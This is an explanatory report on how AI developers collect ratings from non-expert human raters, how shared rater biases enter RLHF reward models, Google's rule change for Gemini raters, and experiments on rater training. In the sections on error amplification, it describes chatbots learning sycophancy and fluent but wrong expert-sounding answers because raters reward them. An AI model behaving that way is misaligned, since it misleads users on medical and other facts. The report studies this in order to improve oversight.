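# Training human raters to evaluate technical claims in AI outputs

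## What non-expert raters judge and what training can change

Raters are people whom AI developers and researchers pay or ask to judge the output of AI systems, or to label data for training or testing them. They read chatbot answers and record which of two is better, or whether an answer contains mistakes. Developers use these records to train new models and to compare finished ones. Many of the answers deal with medicine, law, mathematics or programming. A non-expert rater is one with no professional knowledge of the answer's subject, so the same person can be an expert on some answers and a non-expert on others.

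Developers often prepare raters with written instructions, practice tasks or meetings. This might help non-experts tell right technical answers from wrong ones and make them less inclined to believe an answer because it sounds expert. It might also only make them suspicious of every answer, which is easy to mistake for an improvement.

Both experts and non-experts do this work. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes the recruiting firm Mercor, whose AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average and go to doctors, litigators and air traffic controllers, among others. Mercor also seeks "generalists" at $50 an hour to review AI search output for errors.

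### How developers collect and use ratings

Raters' most common task is to compare two answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 such comparisons. Each rater read a user's request and two answers, then chose one of six grades ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. Raters could also mark both answers invalid. The scale has no midpoint and no option for raters who cannot tell which answer is right.

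The same raters also scored each answer from one to five on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, using a rubric that describes what earns each score. The rubric separates correctness from expert-sounding language. The professional language of a doctor or lawyer earns five points for complexity, but complexity should normally have no direct effect on which answer raters prefer. Raters may not manage to keep the two apart. Wang and colleagues found terms to do with correctness in 62.4% of the reasons raters wrote for science and engineering questions, but a rater can write "more accurate" about a wrong answer.

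Labelling is the simplest task. The rater assigns a category to an item, such as "yes" or "no" for whether an answer contains invented facts.

Developers turn comparisons into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second AI system that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number r. They adjusted it until the numbers predicted the raters' choices by this rule:

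P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Finally, the chatbot wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the chatbot towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No human read the answers at this stage, so whatever the reward model had learned from the raters affected the score of every answer.

Developers can skip human raters where a program can check the result, as it can for much of mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues note that human feedback remains important where answers are hard to verify.

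### How a shared error gets into the model

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with tablets for high blood pressure. One answer is short and correct. It says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these tablets, harm the kidneys, so the user should ask a pharmacist. The other is wrong, but it explains in fluent pharmacological terms that the two drugs cannot interact because they leave the body by separate routes. Suppose also that non-expert raters see 1,000 pairs like this and choose the wrong, learned-sounding answer in 600 of them.

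The reward model fits these choices by scoring the learned-sounding answer higher by ln(600/400), or about 0.41. Training can amplify this small difference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard result for the ideal outcome of such training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. In the example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. If the chatbot originally gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, it would do so about 65% of the time at β = 5.

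Random errors have a different effect. If the raters had guessed, they would have split 500 to 500, the reward model would have learned no preference between the two kinds of answer, and training would not have changed the chatbot's behaviour. If they had chosen the right answer 600 times and made random errors the other 400, training would still have pushed the chatbot towards right answers.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common under this kind of training exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential reward weight e^(βr). They tested this on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average in roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.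 On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of many answers made the chatbot more sycophantic, and on the rest it made the chatbot less sycophantic. The proof also covers a different fault, sounding like a specialist. One explanation they suggest, which applies directly to non-experts, is that raters who share the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it, even if they have no wish to flatter anyone.

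Hiring more raters does not fix this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that an influence that shifts many people's preferences the same way can bias the reward even when each person judges independently. The usual statistical refinements don't obviously help either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that gives each rater a parameter for how closely their choices follow the underlying order of quality, which accounts for careless raters but not for a bias that all raters share.

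The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, in a table of common errors in preference data. The remedies it gives are fact-checking, expert labels and tying answers to retrieved documents, and they do not include training the raters.

### Deference to claimed expertise

Deference to claimed expertise means accepting a claim because its source or wording signals expertise, without assessing the content. Everyone does this, usually with good reason. Deferring is reasonable when the source is usually right and the reader cannot reliably check the claim. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain kind of medical question correctly 95% of the time, while a layperson who checks its answers judges them correctly only 60% of the time. The layperson will be right 95% of the time by believing every answer, and much less often by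 relying on their own checks.

A rater's job is different, because the developer already has the 100 answers and wants to know which five are wrong. A rater who defers to the AI accepts all 100 and scores 95% for accuracy, but those ratings don't help the developer find the five errors. If the answers also differ in style, the ratings are worse than useless, because the reward model learns which wording raters believe.

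Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, provide evidence about facts, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. For factual questions, such as whether a chatbot has given the right medication dose, Coyne recommends treating ratings as evidence and choosing raters for their expertise in the subject. A rating based on how authoritative the answer sounds is not independent evidence about the dose.

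Some reliance on experts is harmless here. A rater who looks up a dose in an official drug reference is also trusting experts, but those experts have no connection to the answer, and the rater is comparing what the answer says with what the reference says. Wang and colleagues let their raters check facts with a search engine but not with AI tools. Raters who cannot check an answer can also decline to rate it. In that project, raters outside the programming group had to skip tasks involving non-trivial code, and everyone had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This rule keeps non-experts from rating the answers most likely to mislead them, but it also means there are no ratings of such answers.

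### Three ways to prepare a rater

A rater might lack knowledge of the subject, a procedure for checking claims, a sense of where chatbots typically go wrong, or an understanding of the rating scale that matches other raters'. The common forms of preparation differ in which of these they can provide.

A briefing is information or instructions that raters read or watch before starting, with no practice. It can state a few facts, lay out a procedure (look up every drug named in the answer), describe typical errors (chatbots invent references) or tell raters what to value. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. Such an instruction can change which answer raters prefer without making them better at spotting falsehoods. A briefing also gives raters no way to find out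 that they have misapplied it.

A tutorial adds practice. Raters judge sample items and then see the correct judgement with an explanation. This requires gold items, whose correct judgement is already known, and for technical answers an expert has to prepare them. A tutorial can convey everything a briefing can, and it also shows raters their own mistakes. It is not yet clear whether the skill transfers to new subjects and tasks. Someone who has practised on twenty answers about drug interactions may have learned to check claims, or may have learned only some pharmacology, which won't help with a question about tenancy law.

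Companies often use practice tasks to screen raters as well as train them. Raters for HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, took a training course with preliminary assignments, and only those who passed were admitted. Good work from those raters does not show that the course taught them anything, since the test would have selected the better raters anyway.

In a calibration session, raters score the same items, compare their scores and settle how to apply the scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and that each rater can be consistent while measuring a different thing. A session can reveal these differences. It is less clear that it can supply subject knowledge, unless someone in the room has it. It can raise agreement, which is how often raters give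 the same judgement, without raising accuracy, because raters who all trust the same jargon will also agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists calibration tasks as a remedy for raters whose labels drift over time, which is a problem of consistency.

Raters can use a scale differently without differing in skill. In the NVIDIA data, raters from one contractor mostly gave clear verdicts, while raters from another, who handled the non-English material, clustered near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor may have trained its raters, openly or not, to judge more strongly. They also offer another possible explanation, that the non-English requests were easier and the answers to them closer in quality.

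All of this takes time, which raters do not always get. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor for a leading AI laboratory said that the introduction to the work lacked human guidance, and that the client soon sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for assignments that ran over. A checking procedure is of little use to raters who lose pay if they take the time to follow it. So whether people can be trained as judges, a question the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell raised in 2019, depends partly on working conditions.

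### Telling better judgement from suspicion

A rater makes a false acceptance by accepting a wrong answer and a false rejection by rejecting a right one. The number of false acceptances alone cannot show whether training has worked, because a rater who rejects every answer makes none.

Psychologists separate skill from caution with signal detection theory, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. The theory supposes that every answer leaves the rater with an impression of how correct it is. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater accepts any answer whose impression passes some threshold. Let H be the share of right answers that the rater accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. Then:

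d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers leave, in standard deviations. At zero the rater cannot tell them apart. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative value means a readiness to accept and a positive value a readiness to reject. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

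Suppose a rater judges 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones on three occasions:

| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40 | 25 | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After a warning | 32 | 17 | 65% | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| After useful training | 40 | 13 | 77% | 1.49 | −0.10 |

The warning cuts false acceptances from 25 to 17 but raises false rejections from 10 to 18, so the total number of errors is unchanged and d′ has, if anything, fallen slightly. Reporting only the drop in false acceptances would make the warning look successful, when it has only made the rater more suspicious by raising the threshold for accepting a claim. Useful training improves the rater's judgement, so false acceptances fall further, to 13, while false rejections stay at 10 and d′ nearly doubles.

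Accuracy alone would have caught the difference here, but only because half the answers were wrong. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the same acceptance rates give 77% correct verdicts before the warning and 64% after it. With mostly wrong answers, the warning would seem to help a great deal. Suspicion can be useful when errors are common or when a false acceptance does far more harm than a false rejection, but it doesn't make raters better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Jury instructions are a real example of a briefing with this effect. Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses from 1976 which found that instructing jurors on the meaning of reasonable doubt changed their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

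The measures assume that impressions are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, which cannot be tested with accept-or-reject data. Small samples are a bigger problem in practice. For one rater and 100 answers, the standard error of d′ is roughly 0.27, so even the rise from 0.84 to 1.49 would fall just short of conventional statistical significance. A convincing study needs many raters or many answers.

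A rater comparing two answers needs no threshold and only has to decide which impression is stronger. Under the same assumptions, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair, the untrained rater would choose correctly about 72% of the time, the warned rater 71% and the usefully trained rater 85%. A general warning therefore barely changes accuracy in the format that RLHF relies on most. A warning specifically about technical language can have a larger effect, because it counts against only one answer in the pair. It would help with the ibuprofen question, but it would push the rater towards the wrong answer when the right one uses the specialist wording.

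## Google's instruction to rate Gemini answers outside one's expertise

Until December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini, for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Google then changed the rule to read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Google told them instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field. TechCrunch broke the story after viewing internal guidelines, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives both versions of the rule.

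Raters could still skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and they needed to sign a special consent form before evaluating it. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass a task to someone better able to judge it.

Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released that week, which tests whether a model's answer accurately reflects the material it was given. The benchmark would not detect a wrong drug dose in an answer to a user who supplied no document.

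The word "directly" matters because under RLHF no rating alters a chatbot directly; a reward model comes in between. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Google's search engine, where the individual scores of about 16,000 contractors move no page up or down, but their combined scores help to test and train the rankings. At GlobalLogic, one former schoolteacher graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted instructions used to train Google's products, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Some of the firm's work therefore did feed into training, though this doesn't show that the ratings under the new rule did. Even if Google used those ratings only for measurement, an error shared by many raters could still do damage, because a team choosing between two versions of Gemini would tend to pick the one whose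 mistakes raters failed to notice.

### The raters and their preparation

GlobalLogic had raters who could have taken some of the harder questions. In May 2025 it employed about 1,400 raters on its Google contract, down from 1,800 in January. Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more, but Fraizer reports that they did the same kind of work as generalists. Under the new rule, a rater with a doctorate in biology could work within their field on one task and have to rate an answer about tax law on the next.

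The fullest account of how such raters prepare is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two organizations surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and workers' networks, so dissatisfied people may be over-represented, and the respondents worked for many firms besides GlobalLogic. Of those surveyed, 15% called their training highly effective and 36% called it ineffective, while 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

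One GlobalLogic worker described almost no training, a 97% accuracy target, and written guidelines that did not cover the range of answers raters had to judge. A worker at Telus, another contractor, said his employer tested raters every week but trained them only for ordinary tasks. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators had the same 97% target and that the firm forbade them to ask each other too many questions.

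Raters also worked under short time limits. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes per task. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that raters for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had three minutes. Short limits also suggest a reason for restricting skips that is unrelated to expertise. More than 60% of respondents to the union survey said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because they had too little time, and an employer cannot easily tell these raters from those who don't know the subject.

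Other developers have bought more expertise. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier supply programmers, lawyers and investment bankers to companies including OpenAI and Meta, bianet reports. Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2% of applicants, but its selection method is not clearly a test of subject knowledge. An AI avatar interviews applicants by video and assesses the technical depth of their answers, but also their cadence, enunciation and pacing, which affect how expert they sound.

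Hiring an expert does not guarantee an expert's judgement either. In September 2026, the technology outlet 404 Media reported that contractors had lost work on ChatGPT projects for using AI to do their rating. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays the report, including Mercor's statement that its contracts ban this. A rater who asks a chatbot whether an answer is right is relying on another system that may make the same mistake.

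Specialists' work can also be marked down by reviewers who lack their expertise. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that this had happened to one of the worker's responses. Managers advised producing more good work to raise the average, rather than appealing. Experiences like this may teach raters to write what a non-expert reviewer will accept.

### What a rating is supposed to be

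Whether Google's rule was a mistake depends on what it wanted from its raters. Published projects have differed on this, and Coyne compares three from 2022.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted raters to reproduce the researchers' own preferences. They screened applicants by how closely their rankings matched the researchers', with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off on one test, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI and did not filter them by agreement. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

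None of these criteria tests whether a rater knows medicine or law. The DeepMind approach reduces the need for such knowledge, because a non-expert can usually see that an answer recommends buying a particular share without knowing whether the recommendation is sound. But it works only for rules about what an answer contains. Raters would still need expertise to apply a rule against giving incorrect financial information.

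Whether a rater should skip a question depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence or exercising authority on the public's behalf. The old rule fits the first two. If raters extend Google's judgement, a rater who cannot tell what Google would say about a dose should pass the question to someone who can. If ratings are evidence about facts, Coyne accepts that a developer may exclude people who lack expertise in the subject.

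The new rule makes more sense under the third role. A developer that wants the public's view on how a chatbot should handle a political controversy needs a representative group, and the group stops being representative if everyone who feels unqualified can leave. The same holds when ratings are evidence about people's preferences. If Google wanted to know whether ordinary readers could follow an explanation of a tax rule, it would have needed to ask ordinary readers rather than accountants.

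Checks on raters' work should vary in the same way. Agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are all trying to identify the same fact, but a poor one when the developer wants to record how opinions differ. An instruction that doesn't state the purpose of the ratings produces what Coyne calls fragmentation. Some raters guess at company policy, some report their own opinion and some estimate what most people think, and the reward model is trained on a mixture of the three. "Rate the parts of the prompt you understand" has this weakness, since it specifies what raters should leave out but not what their remaining judgement is for.

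### How much knowledge is missing

For factual questions, training would have to make up for the difference between a non-expert and a specialist. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives one measure of that difference. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. Each has four options, so guessing would give 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts got 34% right after averaging more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access, while people who held or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field got 65%.

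By September 2026 models scored far higher than both groups. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, at 95.45% on the hardest 198 questions. The human scores are not directly comparable because they come from the full set. The subset should be harder for non-experts, since it contains only questions that two specialists had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong.

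For a rough estimate of the effect on rating, suppose a model answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly. A rater works out each answer alone and rejects the model's answer whenever the two differ. Suppose also that the rater's errors are unrelated to the model's and fall evenly across the three wrong options.

| Rater | Right answers rejected (of 95) | Wrong answers rejected (of 5) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
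| Non-expert, 34% correct | 63 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Specialist, 65% correct | 33 | 4 | 1.58 |

Both raters catch about four of the five errors, but the non-expert does so by rejecting two-thirds of all answers. The non-expert's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones would have to rise more than fourfold to match the specialist's. Even the specialist wrongly rejects about eight correct answers for each error caught, so hiring experts no longer solves the problem on questions where models outperform experts.

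GPQA probably overstates the gap for everyday questions, because its questions were designed to be hard to answer by web search. Looking up whether ibuprofen interacts with a common blood pressure tablet is much easier. Raters also see a proposed answer with its reasoning, which may help them check the answer or may persuade them that it is right. Still, the GPQA non-experts were skilled, could search freely and had at least six times as long as a rater with five minutes. Advice to search more carefully would have added little. A short tutorial would need to teach them either the science itself or a way of testing answers that they had not already found.

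### Following a wrong label

A rater who cannot judge an answer may simply accept what the AI asserts. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in a related task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, meaning that the praise was specific and referred to the student's effort. Everyone first completed a training module of guidelines and explained examples, then judged 20 items in each of five conditions. In one condition they worked alone. In the other four they saw a verdict from GPT-4, either by itself or with highlighted passages, written reasons or both.

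The researchers made four of every 20 AI verdicts wrong. When a bare verdict was wrong, the tutors followed it 66.0% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. These figures overstate the AI's influence because the items were already hard. Without AI help, the tutors got 51.6% of the corresponding items wrong and the Prolific participants 53.6%. The wrong verdicts therefore added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the Prolific participants'.

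It would be natural to conclude that expertise protected the tutors. The figures for correct labels suggest otherwise. If "accepting" means giving the same verdict as the AI, the published averages yield the following values of discrimination and threshold:

| Group and display | Followed right labels | Followed wrong labels | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, label only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
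| Prolific, label only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.42 | −0.90 |
| Tutors, label and reasons | 84.4% | 75.0% | 0.34 | −0.84 |
| Prolific, label and reasons | 88.5% | 79.7% | 0.37 | −1.02 |

The tutors were no better at telling right labels from wrong ones, but they had a higher threshold for accepting either. Written reasons lowered the threshold in both groups without improving their ability to tell right labels from wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly found that reasons made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, with no significant change in accuracy. The d′ values come from group averages, and the wrong labels fell on harder items, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the absolute numbers.

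Deferring to the AI helped in this experiment. The AI was right 80% of the time, and the Prolific participants, who followed it more, were right on 74.7% of all items, compared with 71.2% for the tutors. The groups also differed less in knowledge than one might expect from their names. Working alone after the briefing, the tutors scored 69.6% and the Prolific participants 71.4%, a difference well within chance. The study is therefore better evidence about professional confidence than about how a doctor's knowledge helps in judging a medical answer.

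The experiment resembles the Gemini case in one respect, since people had to accept or reject an AI's assertion about something that most of them did not do for a living. But the subject was not very technical. Three of every four wrong labels also called good praise bad, so people who followed them usually rejected something good, whereas developers worry about raters accepting something bad. People followed wrong labels despite the briefing, but because everyone received it, the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed more of them without it.

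### Rating only the parts one understands

Google's defence of the new rule has some merit. A non-expert can judge an answer's formatting, grammar, tone and length, and can see whether it addresses the question or gives as many examples as the user asked for. A non-expert may be better than a specialist at judging whether a lay reader can follow an explanation, because specialists fill in missing steps without noticing. Non-experts can also check whether a figure in the answer matches the page it cites, if they have enough time.

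Judging correctness takes expertise, and so does judging completeness, though it may not seem to. A rater who does not know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people taking certain blood pressure tablets will not notice when an answer omits the warning. Raters may also misjudge which parts they understand. The claim that two drugs cannot interact because they leave the body by separate routes is wrong but easy to follow, so a rater could sincerely report having understood it and see no need to write a note.

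Even perfectly honest ratings of style can mislead once a developer combines them with ratings of content. Suppose two answers receive marks from one to five for correctness and for style, and the developer averages the two marks. The non-expert, unable to judge correctness, gives both answers a neutral three:

| | Correct but plain answer | Wrong but polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, as a specialist marks it | 5 | 1 |
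| Style, as both raters mark it | 3 | 5 |
| Specialist's average | 4 | 3 |
| Non-expert's average | 3 | 4 |

The wrong answer wins even though the non-expert judged style correctly and claimed no knowledge of the subject. Its lead grows if the non-expert leaves correctness blank, because the correct answer then scores 3 and the wrong one 5. If the developer pools many raters, the correct answer wins only when specialists outnumber non-experts. Giving correctness twice the weight of style lowers the share of specialists needed to a quarter. The harm is greatest when wrong answers tend to be more polished, and training a chatbot to please non-expert raters can create that tendency.

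It follows from Coyne's analysis that ratings should be collected separately, with specialists judging facts and a wider group judging clarity or offensiveness. Coyne cites earlier research in which rating individual qualities worked better than giving a single overall rating, but acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each quality counts when the ratings are combined in training. Google's raters had to flag tasks they did not fully understand, so the company had the information to set aside their correctness ratings on those tasks. Google did not say in its statement to Engadget whether it did so.

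## Three short trainings for people judging GPT-3 text

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few experiments to compare a briefing with tutorials. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, guessed whether a passage was written by a person or by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Current models write far better, so the accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the comparison between ways of preparing raters is still useful.

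Each rater read five passages of one kind: stories, local news articles or recipes. For each kind, 130 people rated passages from a set of 50 human texts and 50 GPT-3 texts. Raters chose one of four answers, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and then explained their choice or suggested how to make the text seem more human.

Untrained raters were right 49.9% of the time when judging whether a person or GPT-3 had written a text, no better than chance. A separate group judging text from the older GPT-2 was right 57.9% of the time. The raters' comments suggest a reason for the poor results with GPT-3. Many relied on spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well, and they cited the same features as evidence for opposite conclusions. One gave "Lack of oxford comma. A computer would know better." as a reason for thinking a person had written the text.

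### The three trainings

Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new raters, 130 for each combination of training and kind of text, and gave each rater a short training before the same task.

The instructions told raters to watch for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements. They warned that people also make spelling and grammar mistakes, and that a text in the right style may still come from a machine. The researchers drew this advice partly from a pilot in which the most accurate judges had noticed repetition and said less about style. Raters earned $1.25, the same as untrained raters.

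The examples training was a tutorial with three practice passages. Raters guessed the source of each one, then saw the correct answer and a short explanation, for instance that a machine-written story was repetitive and did not progress. Raters earned $1.75 because of the extra reading.

The comparison training used the same three passages but paired each human-written passage with a machine-written one, and vice versa, that began with the same prompt. Raters picked the passage they thought a machine had written, then saw the answer and the same explanation. The training paid $2.25.

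Clark and colleagues also tried a fourth training, in which raters rewrote machine text to make it sound more human. They abandoned it because fewer than 30% of the workers stayed and more than half of the submitted work was unusable. Training that takes more effort may require different workers or better pay.

### What the trainings changed

In the table, "accepting" a text means judging that a human wrote it. The acceptance rates, d′ and c are calculated from the published averages for the three kinds of text.

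| Training | Correct | Human texts accepted | GPT-3 texts accepted | d′ | c | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 64% | 0.02 | −0.37 | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 65% | 61% | 0.11 | −0.33 | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 61% | 50% | 0.27 | −0.14 | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 55% | 50% | 0.13 | −0.06 | 53% |

Only the examples training produced a statistically significant gain overall. Its effect size, measured by Cohen's d (which is different from d′), was 0.25, meaning that the average rater improved by a quarter of the standard deviation between raters, or about one more correct verdict in every 18 texts. Accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none of these gains was significant on its own. Each kind of text had only a third of the raters, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the training failed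 for stories or recipes. There is little sign that it helped with news.

Both tutorials in Clark and colleagues' study cut the share of GPT-3 texts that passed as human from 64% to 50%. But raters who had the comparison training also judged 45% of the human texts to be machine-written, up from 35%, while those who had the examples training did so for 39%. The comparison training, which was the most expensive, seems mostly to have made raters more suspicious. But the difference between the tutorials is small enough to be chance, so it is not a good reason to avoid paired examples.

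The baseline is also a problem because the untrained raters came from the earlier run, and Clark and colleagues do not describe assigning people at random to training or no training. Workers recruited for the second run may have differed from the earlier ones in some way that affected their scores. The gain was only five points, so even a modest difference would matter.

The examples training had a much larger effect on what raters paid attention to. In samples of 150 comments, the share of reasons about content, such as factual accuracy and common sense, rose from 24.6% to 50.0%. The share about form fell from 47.1% to 32.5%, and raters less often cited what they thought machines could or could not write. Their reasons were more sensible, but they still got 45% of the texts wrong.

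Agreement between raters stayed very low. Clark and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest value was 0.11, among raters who judged stories after reading the written instructions, and those raters were right exactly half the time.

### More confidence than accuracy

After the examples training, raters were more confident, giving "definitely" answers 65% of the time instead of 50%. Their accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

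If raters were equally likely to be wrong whether they answered "definitely" or "possibly", then 25% of all answers would have been both definite and wrong before the training (half of 50%), and 29% after it (45% of 65%). The training would have reduced the total number of mistakes but increased the number of confident ones. Clark and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for definite answers, so the true figure after training could be lower, but not below about 10%, because trained raters were wrong 45% of the time and hedged only 35% of the time.

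This matters to a developer who gives confident verdicts more weight, or who sends only hesitant ones to a specialist, because a confident mistake then does more damage than a hesitant one.

It is unclear why the examples had this effect. The explanations alone cannot account for it, since raters in the comparison group read the same ones and gave definite answers only 53% of the time. Perhaps practising the exact task they were about to do made raters feel they had mastered it.

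More feedback may correct the problem. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model. They randomly assigned people to learn the right answer after every pair or to get no feedback until the end. Neither group got explanations or advice on what to look for. Over 17 pairs, people given feedback after each pair were right 65.1% of the time and the others 55.4% (a d′, which measures discrimination, of about 0.55 against 0.19). General suspicion of AI could not have produced the difference, because every pair contained one text of each kind.

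Average confidence was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Without feedback, however, people did worst when they were most confident, and were right less than half the time at the top of the scale. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more accurate. The people without feedback seem to have relied on stereotypes, such as that AI writes in a static and formal style, and some were consistently wrong as a result. Seeing the correct answers let the other group drop such assumptions.

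This is better evidence that practice with known answers helps than Clark and colleagues had, because participants were assigned at random and practiced for longer. But it is not conclusive. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which immediate feedback did not help. Most of their own participants also had university degrees, and many were students or volunteers from a laboratory's pool rather than paid raters.

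### Guessing the author and checking the claim

In both experiments, raters had to judge whether a person or a machine had written the text. Raters of technical answers have to judge whether a claim is true, and machine-written claims can be true. For example, a chatbot that says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure is correct. Learning to recognise AI prose, even perfectly, would not help a rater check that claim, and might lead them to mark the answer down for sounding like a chatbot.

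The cues also go out of date. Repetition and factual errors were reasonable signs of GPT-3 text, but a rater who still relied on them would miss much of what current models write. Experience with newer models may be a better guide. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes people who detect AI text accurately. They all use language models regularly and have a background in writing or editing. The researchers selected them through trial questions and did not train them.

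People judging GPT-3 text, like those rating technical claims, are tempted to judge by style. Clark and colleagues' instructions told raters that a text which "looks right" might still be machine-made, much as a developer might tell raters that an answer which sounds expert might still be wrong. The share of GPT-3 texts they mistook for human writing fell only from 64% to 61%. Raters checking a fact have an advantage over these workers because they can often look it up, but they may be at a disadvantage if unfamiliar technical prose gives them fewer cues. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* tested how well people tell human from AI texts and found an average d′ of 0.54 for general-interest material and 0.21 for science.

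### Later experiments on errors in AI output

A direct test of rater training would randomly assign non-experts to receive instructions, worked examples or nothing, then ask them to judge technical answers that experts had already marked correct or incorrect. Such tests are rare. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on whether people notice and act on false AI answers. Their summary table covers 18 experiments and lists training as the intervention for only one, which taught management consultants to write prompts. Most of the others changed what the AI displayed, for example by adding sources or highlighting uncertain words.

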